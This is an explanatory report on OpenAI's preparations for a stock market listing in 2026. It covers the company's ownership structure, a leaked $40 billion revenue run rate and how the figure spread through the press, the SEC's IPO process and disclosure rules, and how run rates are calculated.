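# OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing and its $40 billion revenue run rate

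## OpenAI's plan to sell shares and the August 2026 revenue report

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that builds artificial intelligence models and sells access to them. It is best known for ChatGPT, a chatbot with free and paid versions. It also sells Codex, an AI agent that writes software, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for a wider range of tasks. Other businesses pay to run its models inside their own products, and it has a young advertising business. OpenAI (2026) reported that in August it reached more than one billion people a week and more than two million businesses.

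OpenAI wants to be able to sell its shares to the public. A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and a company's first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering (IPO). Until then the company is private, meaning its founders, employees and a limited circle of investors hold all of its stock. In an IPO the company normally issues new shares and keeps the money from selling them. After that, investors trade the shares with each other on a stock exchange. The company gets nothing from those trades, though it can issue more shares later.

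A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. On an exchange, that price changes by the second. For a private company, it comes from the last deal, which a few large investors negotiated privately, perhaps months ago. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), an Associated Press story. That figure is the value of all its shares at the latest price, not money OpenAI has, and nobody has tested that price on the open market.

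OpenAI is preparing to list mainly because it spends more than it earns and needs capital to cover the difference. Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of computing power. In the autumn of 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called an IPO the "most likely path", given the company's size and its need for capital. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which matters if computing power decides the competition. Friar also expected a listing to improve OpenAI's standing, since the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and many outsiders check a listed company's books.

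OpenAI was less definite when it announced on June 8 that it had filed confidential paperwork with the SEC. It had not settled on a date, and it said there were things it wanted to do that would probably be easier as a private company. It had not yet told the public how much money it was making or when it expected a profit. Outsiders judging the company therefore depended on executives' remarks and leaks, which is a large part of why one leaked revenue figure in August got so much attention.

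### What a shareholder would own

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for larger research and products, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors in the subsidiary could earn only up to a cap. Shares with such a cap would be awkward to offer on a stock exchange, where buyers expect their gains to rise with the company's, without limit.

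On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced that arrangement. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. The restructuring also removed the caps. Microsoft, the venture capital firms, the employees and the Foundation all now hold ordinary stock that rises and falls in proportion, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explained, while Altman reportedly took none.

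In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote that the company spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could finish the change, and that it altered several parts of the plan as a result.

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. By June 2026, the valuation had risen by about 70%.

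Those percentages change each time OpenAI issues new shares to raise money, because everyone who doesn't buy ends up with a smaller fraction. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has the best-documented later position of the holders. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced another $30 billion, which would take the group's total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. It was paying in instalments of $10 billion, the second on July 1 and the third due on October 1, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). One can't simply add that 13% to the October list, because whatever SoftBank already owned then was part of the 47%, and its new purchases shrink the other holders' fractions.

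The Foundation has special rights that let it alone appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. Microsoft has no such power, though it owned slightly more stock at the closing. If these rights stay the same after the listing, public shareholders will share in the company's gains and losses but won't be able to choose or remove its directors.

All the Foundation's directors joined the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would also become a non-voting observer within a year.

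The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price after 15 years is more than ten times its October 2025 level, and the higher the price is above that mark, the more shares the Foundation receives. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion. The warrant would dilute other shareholders only if it pays out, and by then any share bought at the October 2025 price would be worth more than ten times as much.

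Critics thought the nonprofit had come off badly. Transformer reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half of the shares. The reasoning was that the nonprofit was giving up its claim on the trillions the company could make if advanced AI goes well, and that "they shouldn't sell it cheap". The warrant gives back some of that claim, since it pays only if the company becomes vastly more valuable. How much it gives back is hard to judge, because OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant". OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

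Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Because the jury's finding concerned the deadline, the outcome does not show that the conversion was proper. It mattered for the listing because the court might have unwound the structure that gives OpenAI ordinary shares to sell if Musk had won.

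### The report of August 13

On August 13, two months after the filing, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. Bloomberg attributed the number to anonymous sources familiar with the company's performance, and OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) gives the fullest summary.

The figure is a run rate, meaning revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a full year. Bloomberg put it at roughly double the rate at the end of 2025, which is broadly consistent with earlier reports. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* cites a report by the news site The Information that put the end-of-2025 figure at $21.4 billion. 鲍's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, notes that Friar had said publicly that the rate was above $20 billion. $40 billion is 1.87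 times $21.4 billion, and the new rate was reported as "more than $40 billion", so it could be a full doubling.

Bloomberg's sources credited part of the acceleration to OpenAI's coding software. Subscriptions and the new advertising business also contributed, and the core consumer business was still growing. Demand for OpenAI's agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had risen sharply. The secondhand accounts give no dollar amounts for any of these, so it's unclear whether advertising, for example, contributed much. OpenAI had also cut the prices of some models to win cost-conscious customers from Anthropic, its closest rival, and from makers of cheaper models. Sales still rose, perhaps partly because of the price cuts.

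Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, told staff in a memo that the run rate had grown by more than 20% in July alone. He also reported 32% growth in revenue from business customers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth*. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) attributes the 32% figure to DealBook, the New York Times business newsletter, and adds that most of that growth came from large enterprises. OpenAI expected business customers to bring in half of its revenue by the end of the year.

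The memo is better evidence than the anonymous $40 billion figure in one respect, because a named executive wrote it. But it gives only growth rates, so it can't confirm the $40 billion without a figure for June. If the July run rate was about $40 billion and had just grown by a fifth, the June rate was about $33 billion. Reaching that from $21.4 billion in six months takes growth of between 7% and 8% a month. On these figures, July's growth was well over twice the average monthly pace of the first half, and a single month like that is weak evidence for any forecast. Revenue from business customers grew faster than the total in July, so revenue from the rest of OpenAI's business grew more slowly.

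Brockman gave the growth figures on August 13 while announcing that OpenAI had hired Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer, the executive in charge of sales. Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cloud security company that Google had recently acquired. Rajic replaced Denise Dresser, the former head of the messaging company Slack, who had held the job only since December 2025.

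OpenAI said that Dresser was leaving to pursue other opportunities, and she described it on LinkedIn as a personal and difficult decision. But sources who spoke to Fortune suggested that OpenAI had decided to let her go, according to *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026), which counted her departure as the fifth shake-up among the company's top executives in a year. Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer for four years, had announced his exit two days earlier. *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (Lazarus, 2026) noted that Fidji Simo, who ran much of the core business, had stepped back in July for health reasons. Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer, had left in April.

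Dresser had been covering for both Lightcap and Simo, according to Axios, and Brockman was now running more of the company and building his own team. The revenue growth that makes the listing attractive to investors happened under people who have since left. Rajic, despite his good record of selling software to large companies, had yet to sell anything for OpenAI, and one of Fortune's sources wondered whether he would still be there in 12 or 18 months.

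### How one report became many

By August 15, English, Chinese, Italian, Ukrainian and Korean outlets had reported the $40 billion figure. Their coverage does not independently confirm it, because every report whose source can be traced leads back to the same Bloomberg story.

PYMNTS linked to Bloomberg, and The Asia Business Daily and Wallstreetcn credited it by name. Other outlets left out the credit. On the morning of August 14, two Chinese sites published short versions within an hour of each other, 中财网's *OpenAI收入运行率超400亿美元 筹备IPO* (2026) and 钛媒体's *OpenAI上市前年化营收突破400亿美元*. Both cite only "people familiar with the matter" and present the facts in nearly the same order as Bloomberg's story. A reader who saw only one of them could easily assume that a Chinese reporter had found separate sources.

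Delo.ua's Ukrainian article, *Творець ChatGPT готується до IPO*, cites a Yahoo Finance article and doesn't mention Bloomberg. But the Yahoo article is almost certainly Bloomberg's text, because its address contains the opening words of Bloomberg's headline and Yahoo Finance regularly republishes other outlets' stories. The details also match, including the July growth, the price cuts, Anthropic's autumn listing and the new revenue chief, so the three reports appear to come from one source.

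Copying also introduced errors. Delo.ua described the second appointment of a revenue chief as a second replacement. The Asia Business Daily gave Anthropic's run rate in May as $4.7 billion instead of $47 billion, which made Anthropic look like a minor competitor when, by its own count, it was ahead of OpenAI. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Just Hit a $40 Billion Run Rate*, on the investing site 24/7 Wall St., that "the company reported" the growth, but OpenAI had not reported it.

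The most consequential mistake appeared in il Giornale's *OpenAI punta all'Ipo con 40 miliardi di ricavi* (2026), an Italian article published on August 15 that names no source. It reports that OpenAI's revenue could exceed $40 billion in 2026 and that the company will list before the end of the year. The revenue claim confuses a run rate with a full year's revenue. OpenAI began the year at barely half its summer pace, so that pace is a poor guide to the total for 2026. The listing date conflicts with what Lazarus had written in Fortune a day earlier, that people expected the IPO sometime in 2027.

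il Giornale also wrote that OpenAI was doubling its rate of growth, where Bloomberg's sources had said that revenue itself had doubled. That odd slip had already turned up the day before in a summary of a piece from the news site Lettera43, in Zazoom's *OpenAI fatturato 2026 oltre i 40 miliardi in vista dell'Ipo* (2026). A third Italian outlet, Quotidiano.net, ran the claim about 2026 revenue too, going by Zazoom's *Verso Wall Street con ricavi a quota 40 miliardi di dollari* (2026). Two newsrooms are unlikely to make the same peculiar mistake independently, so they probably worked from a common Italian text that had garbled the original. It was perfectly possible to get it right. Luna (2026), in *OpenAI verso 40 miliardi di ricavi annualizzati*, credited Bloomberg, kept the word "annualized" and warned that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate the figure differently.

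The number of headlines should hardly affect anyone's confidence in the $40 billion figure, which rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Nobody outside Bloomberg knows who they were or whether they stood to gain from a higher share price. Friar's public statement about 2025 and Brockman's memo about July partly support the figure, making it plausible but not establishing it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, writes that the Financial Times reported its own figure in October, a run rate nearing $50 billion in September. That is compatible with $40 billion in August, but it also comes from press reporting and not from audited accounts.

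In early December 2026 OpenAI was still private and was expected to list in 2027. As of late September it had not confirmed a date, according to The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026).

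## The steps from a confidential filing to a first day of trading

A company has to register shares with the SEC before selling them to the American public. It does this on Form S-1, which describes the company's business, finances and risks. The main part of the form is the prospectus, the document that investors receive. SEC staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but they don't judge whether the shares are worth the price.

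Most of the work happens before the public sees anything. OpenAI has been in that private stage since at least June 2026, so evidence of its progress is patchy.

### Lawyers, banks and accounts

A company usually starts by hiring lawyers, who draft the S-1 and check it against contracts, lawsuits and share records. Citing people familiar with the matter, Pau and Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Selects Law Firms Cooley, Wachtell for IPO Prep* that OpenAI had picked Cooley and Wachtell Lipton Rosen & Katz. They called the choice one of OpenAI's first concrete steps towards a listing. Anthropic chose Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, according to Law360's *Wilson Sonsini, Freshfields Advise Anthropic's IPO Filing*.

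Next, investment banks act as underwriters, advising on timing and price and looking for buyers. In a typical IPO they also buy the new shares from the company at a small discount and immediately resell them at the offering price, keeping the difference as their fee. Investors can sue the underwriters if the prospectus is misleading, so the banks investigate the company themselves and can withdraw if they find a serious problem.

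On June 8, Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could come as soon as the autumn. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Said to Discuss Adding Citigroup, JPMorgan to IPO Lineup* (2026) had described talks with Citigroup and JPMorgan. Unnamed sources identified all four banks, and it isn't clear whether Citigroup and JPMorgan ever joined.

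The company also needs audited accounts, and the number of years they must cover depends on its size. US law has lighter requirements for an "emerging growth company", which must have annual gross revenue below $1.235 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. OpenAI's revenue is far too high to qualify. Its reported run rate at the end of 2025 was almost $1.8 billion a month, and at $40 billion a year it would pass the annual limit in about 11 days.

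According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, emerging growth company status gives smaller companies easier requirements for audits and pay disclosure, and delays before auditors must check their internal controls and before shareholders vote on executive pay. OpenAI gets none of these benefits and will have to show three years of audited income statements, while an emerging growth company can show two. If OpenAI lists in 2027 on its 2026 results, the statements will cover 2024 to 2026. Comparing those years could take some care, because the October 2025 restructuring changed the company's ownership and its obligations to investors.

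An audit can delay a listing for months if the auditor disagrees with the company about, say, when to record a sale. OpenAI has not disclosed whether its auditors have signed off on the accounts it plans to use.

### The confidential draft

Until the JOBS Act of 2012, a US company generally had to publish its first S-1 as soon as it filed, so competitors could study its finances long before anyone knew whether the offering would happen. The act let emerging growth companies submit a draft to the SEC privately, and SEC staff extended this option to larger companies in 2017. According to Cooley PubCo (2025), a blog run by one of OpenAI's two law firms, Congress wanted companies to be able to delay disclosure until they were almost ready to sell shares, or avoid it completely if they dropped the plan.

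The SEC relaxed the procedure again in March 2025. According to the law firm Linklaters, a company may now leave the underwriters' names out of its first draft if it adds them later. The change may have been convenient for OpenAI, which was reportedly still adding banks to its list at the end of May.

OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had "recently submitted" a draft, without giving the submission date. Its statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), gives the reason for the announcement: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." A leak was likely, since Bloomberg had already reported in May that a confidential filing was only weeks away. OpenAI had not decided when it would list, and said only that "it may be a while".

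OpenAI made its announcement after Anthropic had filed its own confidential draft on June 1 and shortly before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, was due to start trading on the Nasdaq on June 12 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The Associated Press described the three companies as racing to Wall Street (*‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI's statement doesn't convey much urgency.

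A confidential draft commits a company to very little. It isn't legally a filing, according to the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of staff answers to common questions. Nobody at the company has to sign it, the auditors don't have to consent to the use of their reports, and the registration fee isn't due until the company files publicly. The company's only real promise, made in a cover letter under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, is to publish the registration statement and the drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow. It doesn't have to publish them if it never holds a roadshow or sells shares.

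Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process* explains that a company that files confidentially can answer the SEC's comments while it watches the market, and then delay or withdraw "without public scrutiny". OpenAI gave up part of that benefit when it announced the draft, because people would now notice if it dropped the plan, though they still wouldn't see its accounts.

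The announcement may also have made it harder for the SEC to keep OpenAI's draft confidential. A law protects the drafts of emerging growth companies from disclosure, but a larger company has to ask the SEC for confidential treatment under a separate rule. SEC staff warn that a public statement about the offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. Nothing suggests that anyone has obtained OpenAI's draft through such a request.

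The June 8 announcement is therefore weak evidence about when OpenAI will list, but better evidence that its preparations were well advanced, since SEC staff expect even a draft to be substantially complete. OpenAI fairly described the submission as giving it "the option to go public sooner". Preparing it mostly required lawyers' and auditors' fees and a good deal of executives' time.

### Comments from the SEC and private soundings of investors

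SEC staff read the draft and send back a letter of questions and requests, usually after about four weeks. The company replies and submits an amended draft. This repeats until the staff have no more comments, which often takes three or four rounds. For a fast-growing software company, many of the questions tend to be about how it records revenue and defines growth figures that fall outside standard accounting.

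By early December, OpenAI's draft had been with the SEC for about six months, long enough for several rounds of comments and replies. SEC staff won't release the letters until at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so people who buy on the first day of trading won't have read them.

A company can't sell shares in an IPO until the SEC declares its S-1 effective, so the agency can hold up the offering by leaving comments open. The latest accounts generally can't be more than about 135 days old at the time of sale, so the figures in OpenAI's June draft are already out of date. From about mid-February, a company whose financial year ends in December must also include audited accounts for the year just finished. Unless OpenAI lists very early in 2027, its prospectus will have to contain audited results for all of 2026.

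During the review, the company can privately present its business to large investors, who indicate whether they would be interested and at roughly what valuation. Bankers call this testing the waters. The investors can't place orders, and their answers aren't binding. A weak response can persuade a company to wait or lower its price.

OpenAI is free to hold testing-the-waters meetings with big institutions and similar professional investors under Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019 for companies of any size. The JOBS Act has a similar provision, but SEC staff say only emerging growth companies can use it. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has held any of these meetings, though it already knows many of the likely buyers. Its last big private round raised $122 billion, which Ghaffary and Lipschultz pointed out was more than SpaceX hoped to raise in its entire IPO.

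### The public S-1 and the roadshow

When the company decides to go ahead, it files the S-1 publicly on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. This version needs signatures, signed audit reports and the registration fee. The company must also publish its original confidential draft and every amendment. If OpenAI lists, anyone can compare what it told the SEC in June 2026 with what it tells investors later.

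At least 15 days must then pass before the roadshow, when executives and bankers present the offering to large investors in a series of meetings. The wait gives analysts, journalists and investors time to read the prospectus. Around the start of the roadshow, the company adds an estimated price range to the prospectus. Investors then place orders with the banks for a number of shares, sometimes with a maximum price. A roadshow usually lasts a week or two, but bad news or a falling market can end it early.

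OpenAI had not published an S-1 by early December, as far as the public record shows. News outlets would report an S-1 from a company this size within minutes of its appearance on EDGAR, so the lack of any report is strong evidence that OpenAI had not published one.

It also makes a 2026 listing practically impossible. If OpenAI filed publicly on Monday, December 7, it couldn't begin a roadshow until December 22, and few fund managers want to hear a pitch over Christmas. This is consistent with what its executives have said. Sarah Friar told employees on August 19 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). In November, Greg Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Brockman's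 statement is weaker, since a company can be ready to list and still choose not to.

### Pricing, allocation, first trades and the lock-up

Once the roadshow is over and the SEC has declared the S-1 effective, the company and its lead banks set the final price, normally the evening before trading starts. They choose a price at which orders comfortably exceed the number of shares on offer. If there are too few orders, they can cut the price, sell fewer shares or call off the deal.

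The banks then decide who gets the shares. They tend to favor large funds they expect to keep them, and most members of the public get few or none at the offering price. Anyone else who wants shares has to buy them from those investors at the market price once trading begins.

A gap between the offer price and the opening price can cost the company money. Suppose it sells 100 million new shares at $50 and they open at $65. The company receives $5 billion, less the banks' fee, and the investors who bought at $50 have a paper gain of $1.5 billion. The company could have raised some of that money by charging more. If the shares open at $40 instead, the company receives the same amount, but its new shareholders' shares are worth a fifth less than they paid.

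Nobody outside the process knows how much stock OpenAI would sell. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) noted in June that the number of shares was unclear because the draft filing was confidential. If OpenAI sold new stock worth 5% of its $852 billion valuation, it would raise about $43 billion.

Employees and early investors usually can't sell their shares right away because they sign a lock-up agreement, a promise to the underwriters not to sell for a set period, often 180 days. The lock-up is a contract rather than an SEC rule, so the underwriters can waive it or release shares in stages. It prevents existing holders from selling large numbers of shares in the first weeks of trading. Its end often puts downward pressure on the price, because far more shares can then be sold. This effect could be large for OpenAI, where existing holders will probably still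 own the vast majority of the shares after the IPO. The prospectus would set out the terms of the lock-up.

The table shows how far along this path OpenAI had got by early December 2026.

| Step | Has OpenAI taken it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring lawyers | Reportedly yes: Cooley and Wachtell | Unnamed sources, via Pau and Muppidi |
| Choosing banks | Reportedly yes: Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley; talks with Citigroup and JPMorgan | Unnamed sources, via Ghaffary and Lipschultz and Bloomberg Law |
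| Audited accounts | Unknown | The draft implies that accounts exist, but a draft doesn't need signed audit reports |
| Confidential draft S-1 | Yes, by June 8, 2026 | OpenAI's own statement |
| SEC comments and amendments | Almost certainly under way | Inferred from the six months since the draft; no letters are public |
| Private soundings of investors | Unknown | The rules allow them, but OpenAI has announced none |
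| Public S-1 | No | No report of one; in November Brockman still spoke of getting ready, according to Kitson |
| Roadshow | No | It can't start until 15 days after a public S-1 |
| Pricing, allocation and first trading | No | OpenAI is still private |
| Lock-up | Terms unknown | The prospectus would give them |

### What OpenAI can say about its revenue before the offering

US law restricts what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares. Before it files a registration statement, it generally can't offer the shares to the public. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to cover publicity that stirs up interest in the stock, even if the publicity never mentions a price. Lawyers call a breach gun-jumping. The restrictions are meant to get investors to rely on the prospectus, where the company is legally responsible for what it says, rather than on hype.

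A confidential draft doesn't lift the ban, because it doesn't count as a filing. OpenAI's June statement relied on a narrow exception, Rule 135, which permits a brief notice that an offering is planned. The notice can include details such as the type of security and the expected timing, but it can't name the underwriters. This is probably why every report about Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley relies on anonymous sources. Another exception, Rule 134, allows fuller announcements, but only after the company files a proper registration statement.

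In the meantime, another SEC rule lets companies keep releasing the kind of factual information they have regularly released before, as long as it is meant for people such as customers and suppliers, not investors. OpenAI can therefore keep announcing products and user numbers. A new revenue figure is riskier, especially with a forecast, because investors are most likely to care about it.

The penalties are more awkward than ruinous. The SEC can make the company delay the offering until the publicity dies down, and people who bought shares after an illegal offer may be able to demand their money back. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google ended up reprinting it in its prospectus.

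OpenAI's executives have been fairly vocal. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) reports that on the day of the June announcement, Sam Altman published a long vision of where AI is heading, including what the company expected to do with any capital it raised. Friar's remarks about 2027 were for employees but appeared in the press the same day, as did the growth rates in Brockman's August memo. A company may talk to its own staff, and there is no public sign that the SEC has objected to any of this. Still, executives at a company with thousands of employees and this much press attention have to assume that an internal memo will reach investors.

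OpenAI declined to comment on the $40 billion figure in the August report. A careful lawyer would have recommended that whether the number was right, too high or too low, so the refusal is not evidence either way. Perversely, the rules also discourage the company from publishing a figure with a definition, while journalists remain free to print a leaked figure without one. If OpenAI had arranged the leak to raise investors' interest, that could have been gun-jumping, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

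### What the prospectus would add

The August report gave one number and some growth rates. A prospectus would contain three years of audited revenue, prepared under standard accounting rules, along with costs, profits or losses, cash and debts. It might also include a run rate, but OpenAI would have to explain the calculation, and SEC staff would have had a chance to question the method. Readers could then check whether the run rate of August 2026 turned into actual sales.

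The prospectus would also include information that leaks have barely covered. OpenAI would have to describe its main contracts, any customer that accounts for a large share of sales, its dealings with major shareholders such as Microsoft, its top executives' pay, how it plans to use the money, and the new shares' voting rights. Investors can sue the company, its directors and the underwriters if any of this is materially false. This is the best reason to trust a prospectus over a leak, since an anonymous source faces no such risk.

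Companies also have to list the risks that could seriously hurt their business, and OpenAI faced a new one in 2026. In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

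A subpoena demands evidence and is not an accusation. The investigation may end without any action, or in a settlement that limits how OpenAI designs or sells its products. Anthropic has said the probe could bring significant costs and force changes to its own models. OpenAI's prospectus would need a similar warning if the probe is still a serious risk when the company files. The FTC began the investigation in the summer, so the draft OpenAI submitted by June 8 probably has nothing about it, and the company would have to add the warning in an amendment.

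In such a warning, OpenAI would have to describe the investigation and its possible consequences, but it couldn't tell investors how likely a bad outcome is, because it wouldn't know. Companies also tend to list every risk they can think of, since leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. The risk section of a large company's prospectus is often dozens of pages long, and a reader can't easily tell which three or four risks worry the executives most.

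### Disclosure after the listing

A company must keep reporting after it lists, but the reporting rules may be looser by the time OpenAI goes public. In May 2026, the SEC proposed greatly reducing what many public companies must disclose.

Under the current rules, a very large company gets only a short grace period after its IPO before it becomes a "large accelerated filer", a category that starts at $700 million of shares in public hands. An outside auditor must then check its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. The proposal would raise the threshold to $2 billion. More importantly for OpenAI, no company of any size would enter the category for at least 60 months after its IPO, according to Accounting Today's *SEC proposes to simplify reporting and auditing requirements*. Until then, the company would be exempt from the auditor's check.

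The SEC wants to give new companies time to settle in, and so encourage more of them to list. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the agency that many of the companies that would benefit are neither small nor inexperienced. One of his examples is GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held stock, which already has its controls audited and would be allowed to stop. He also pointed out that exempt companies could leave risk factors out of their regular reports. OpenAI's investors could then read about something like the FTC investigation in the prospectus and not get a full update on the company's risks for years.

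Other proposals would also loosen the rules for listed companies. One, described by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), would let companies report results every six months instead of every quarter. OpenAI's run rate reportedly rose from $21.4 billion to more than $40 billion in under eight months, so half-yearly accounts would leave investors relying on leaked run rates for longer. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* describes a plan to reduce the number of senior officers whose pay a company must detail. A proposal covered by the law firm Proskauer would let a newly listed company use a short registration form to sell more shares without waiting 12 months, which would suit a company that expects to keep needing capital.

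The May proposals were still under debate at the end of October 2026. If the SEC adopts them before OpenAI lists, the company could go without an outside audit of its internal controls for its first five years of trading, even if it has one of the highest valuations on the American market.

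## What the $40 billion figure counts

Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have to judge its sales mostly by its run rate, which is easy to misread and can include more than people assume. In October 2026, it emerged that the August figure had reportedly included revenue OpenAI no longer received.

### One month times twelve

The formula for a run rate is:

run rate = revenue in the period × (365 ÷ number of days in the period)

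Companies usually calculate a run rate from a single month by multiplying that month's revenue by 12. By that method, a $40 billion run rate means about $3.33 billion of revenue in a month, or $110 million a day. The $40 billion is what OpenAI would take in over a year if every month matched that one, rather than a year's actual revenue. It is not an audited figure, because auditors examine what a company sold in a completed period.

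Fast-growing companies like the run rate because their business may have been half its current size last year. The run rate underestimates revenue over the next twelve months if growth continues and overestimates it if customers leave. Analysts consider it sometimes misleading, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story from October 8.

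The result also depends on whether the company uses revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to comment on how it does the calculation, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The choice of period makes a large difference at OpenAI's growth rates. Suppose revenue grows by 20% a month and reaches $3.33 billion in July. Multiplying July's revenue by 12 gives a run rate of $40 billion. Multiplying the total for May to July by four gives about $34 billion, because revenue was lower in May and June. Multiplying revenue from the last day of July by 365 gives about $44 billion.

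A run rate also depends on which month it is based on. A business that takes in a steady $110 million a day has a run rate of $37 billion if someone multiplies February's revenue by 12, and $41 billion if they use July's, because July has three more days. This doesn't affect monthly subscriptions, which cost the same every month, but it does affect anything customers pay for as they use it.

### Subscriptions, usage and advertising

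Strictly speaking, annual recurring revenue (ARR) is narrower than a run rate because it covers only subscriptions and contracts that customers will probably renew. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot contributes $240 to ARR, and a one-off sale contributes nothing. But people in the AI business use the two terms interchangeably. In *Scoop*, an Axios story from September 29, Mills (2026) used "annual recurring revenue" and "annualized revenue run rate" for the same OpenAI figure.

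Unlike either of these, reported revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts for a finished quarter or year, under accounting rules that determine when a sale counts. If a customer pays for a year in advance, for example, the company records the payment as revenue gradually over that year.

OpenAI's figure can't be ARR in the strict sense, because much of what it sells is billed by usage, such as access for businesses that run its models inside their own products. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, on the technology site Futurism, says OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. If that is right, part of the run rate is a forecast. That part is less reliable than the subscription part, because a business can halve its usage overnight without notice, while a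 subscriber keeps paying until they cancel.

If a company spends $5 million in July having Codex rewrite its old software and then stops, it adds $60 million to OpenAI's run rate for July but pays only $5 million. A new model can have a similar effect if customers try it heavily for a few weeks. OpenAI launched new products over the summer, and 赵 reports in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*, on Wallstreetcn, that Sarah Friar and Bret Taylor credited the company's growth to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex at a staff meeting in late July. Some of July's revenue could have come from short-lived experiments. But the run rate was higher in September than in August and hadn't dropped by the end of November, so most of the extra usage seems to have lasted.

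Advertising is a clearer example of a distorted run rate. In early December, Friar said that ChatGPT ads had reached a $3 billion run rate after a spike on Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on November 30. The rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the ads earned money at the higher rate for two weeks of the year and at the lower rate for the other fifty, they would bring in $2.04 billion, only slightly more than the $2 billion rate before the spike.

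Friar gave both numbers, but *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of a Wall Street Journal story, mentions only the $3 billion and leaves out the shopping season.

### Azure sales in the August figure

Dina reported that the August figure of $40 billion also included revenue OpenAI no longer received, according to a person with knowledge of the figure who later spoke to The Information. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, and OpenAI received revenue from those sales until around April, when the two companies updated their commercial agreement.

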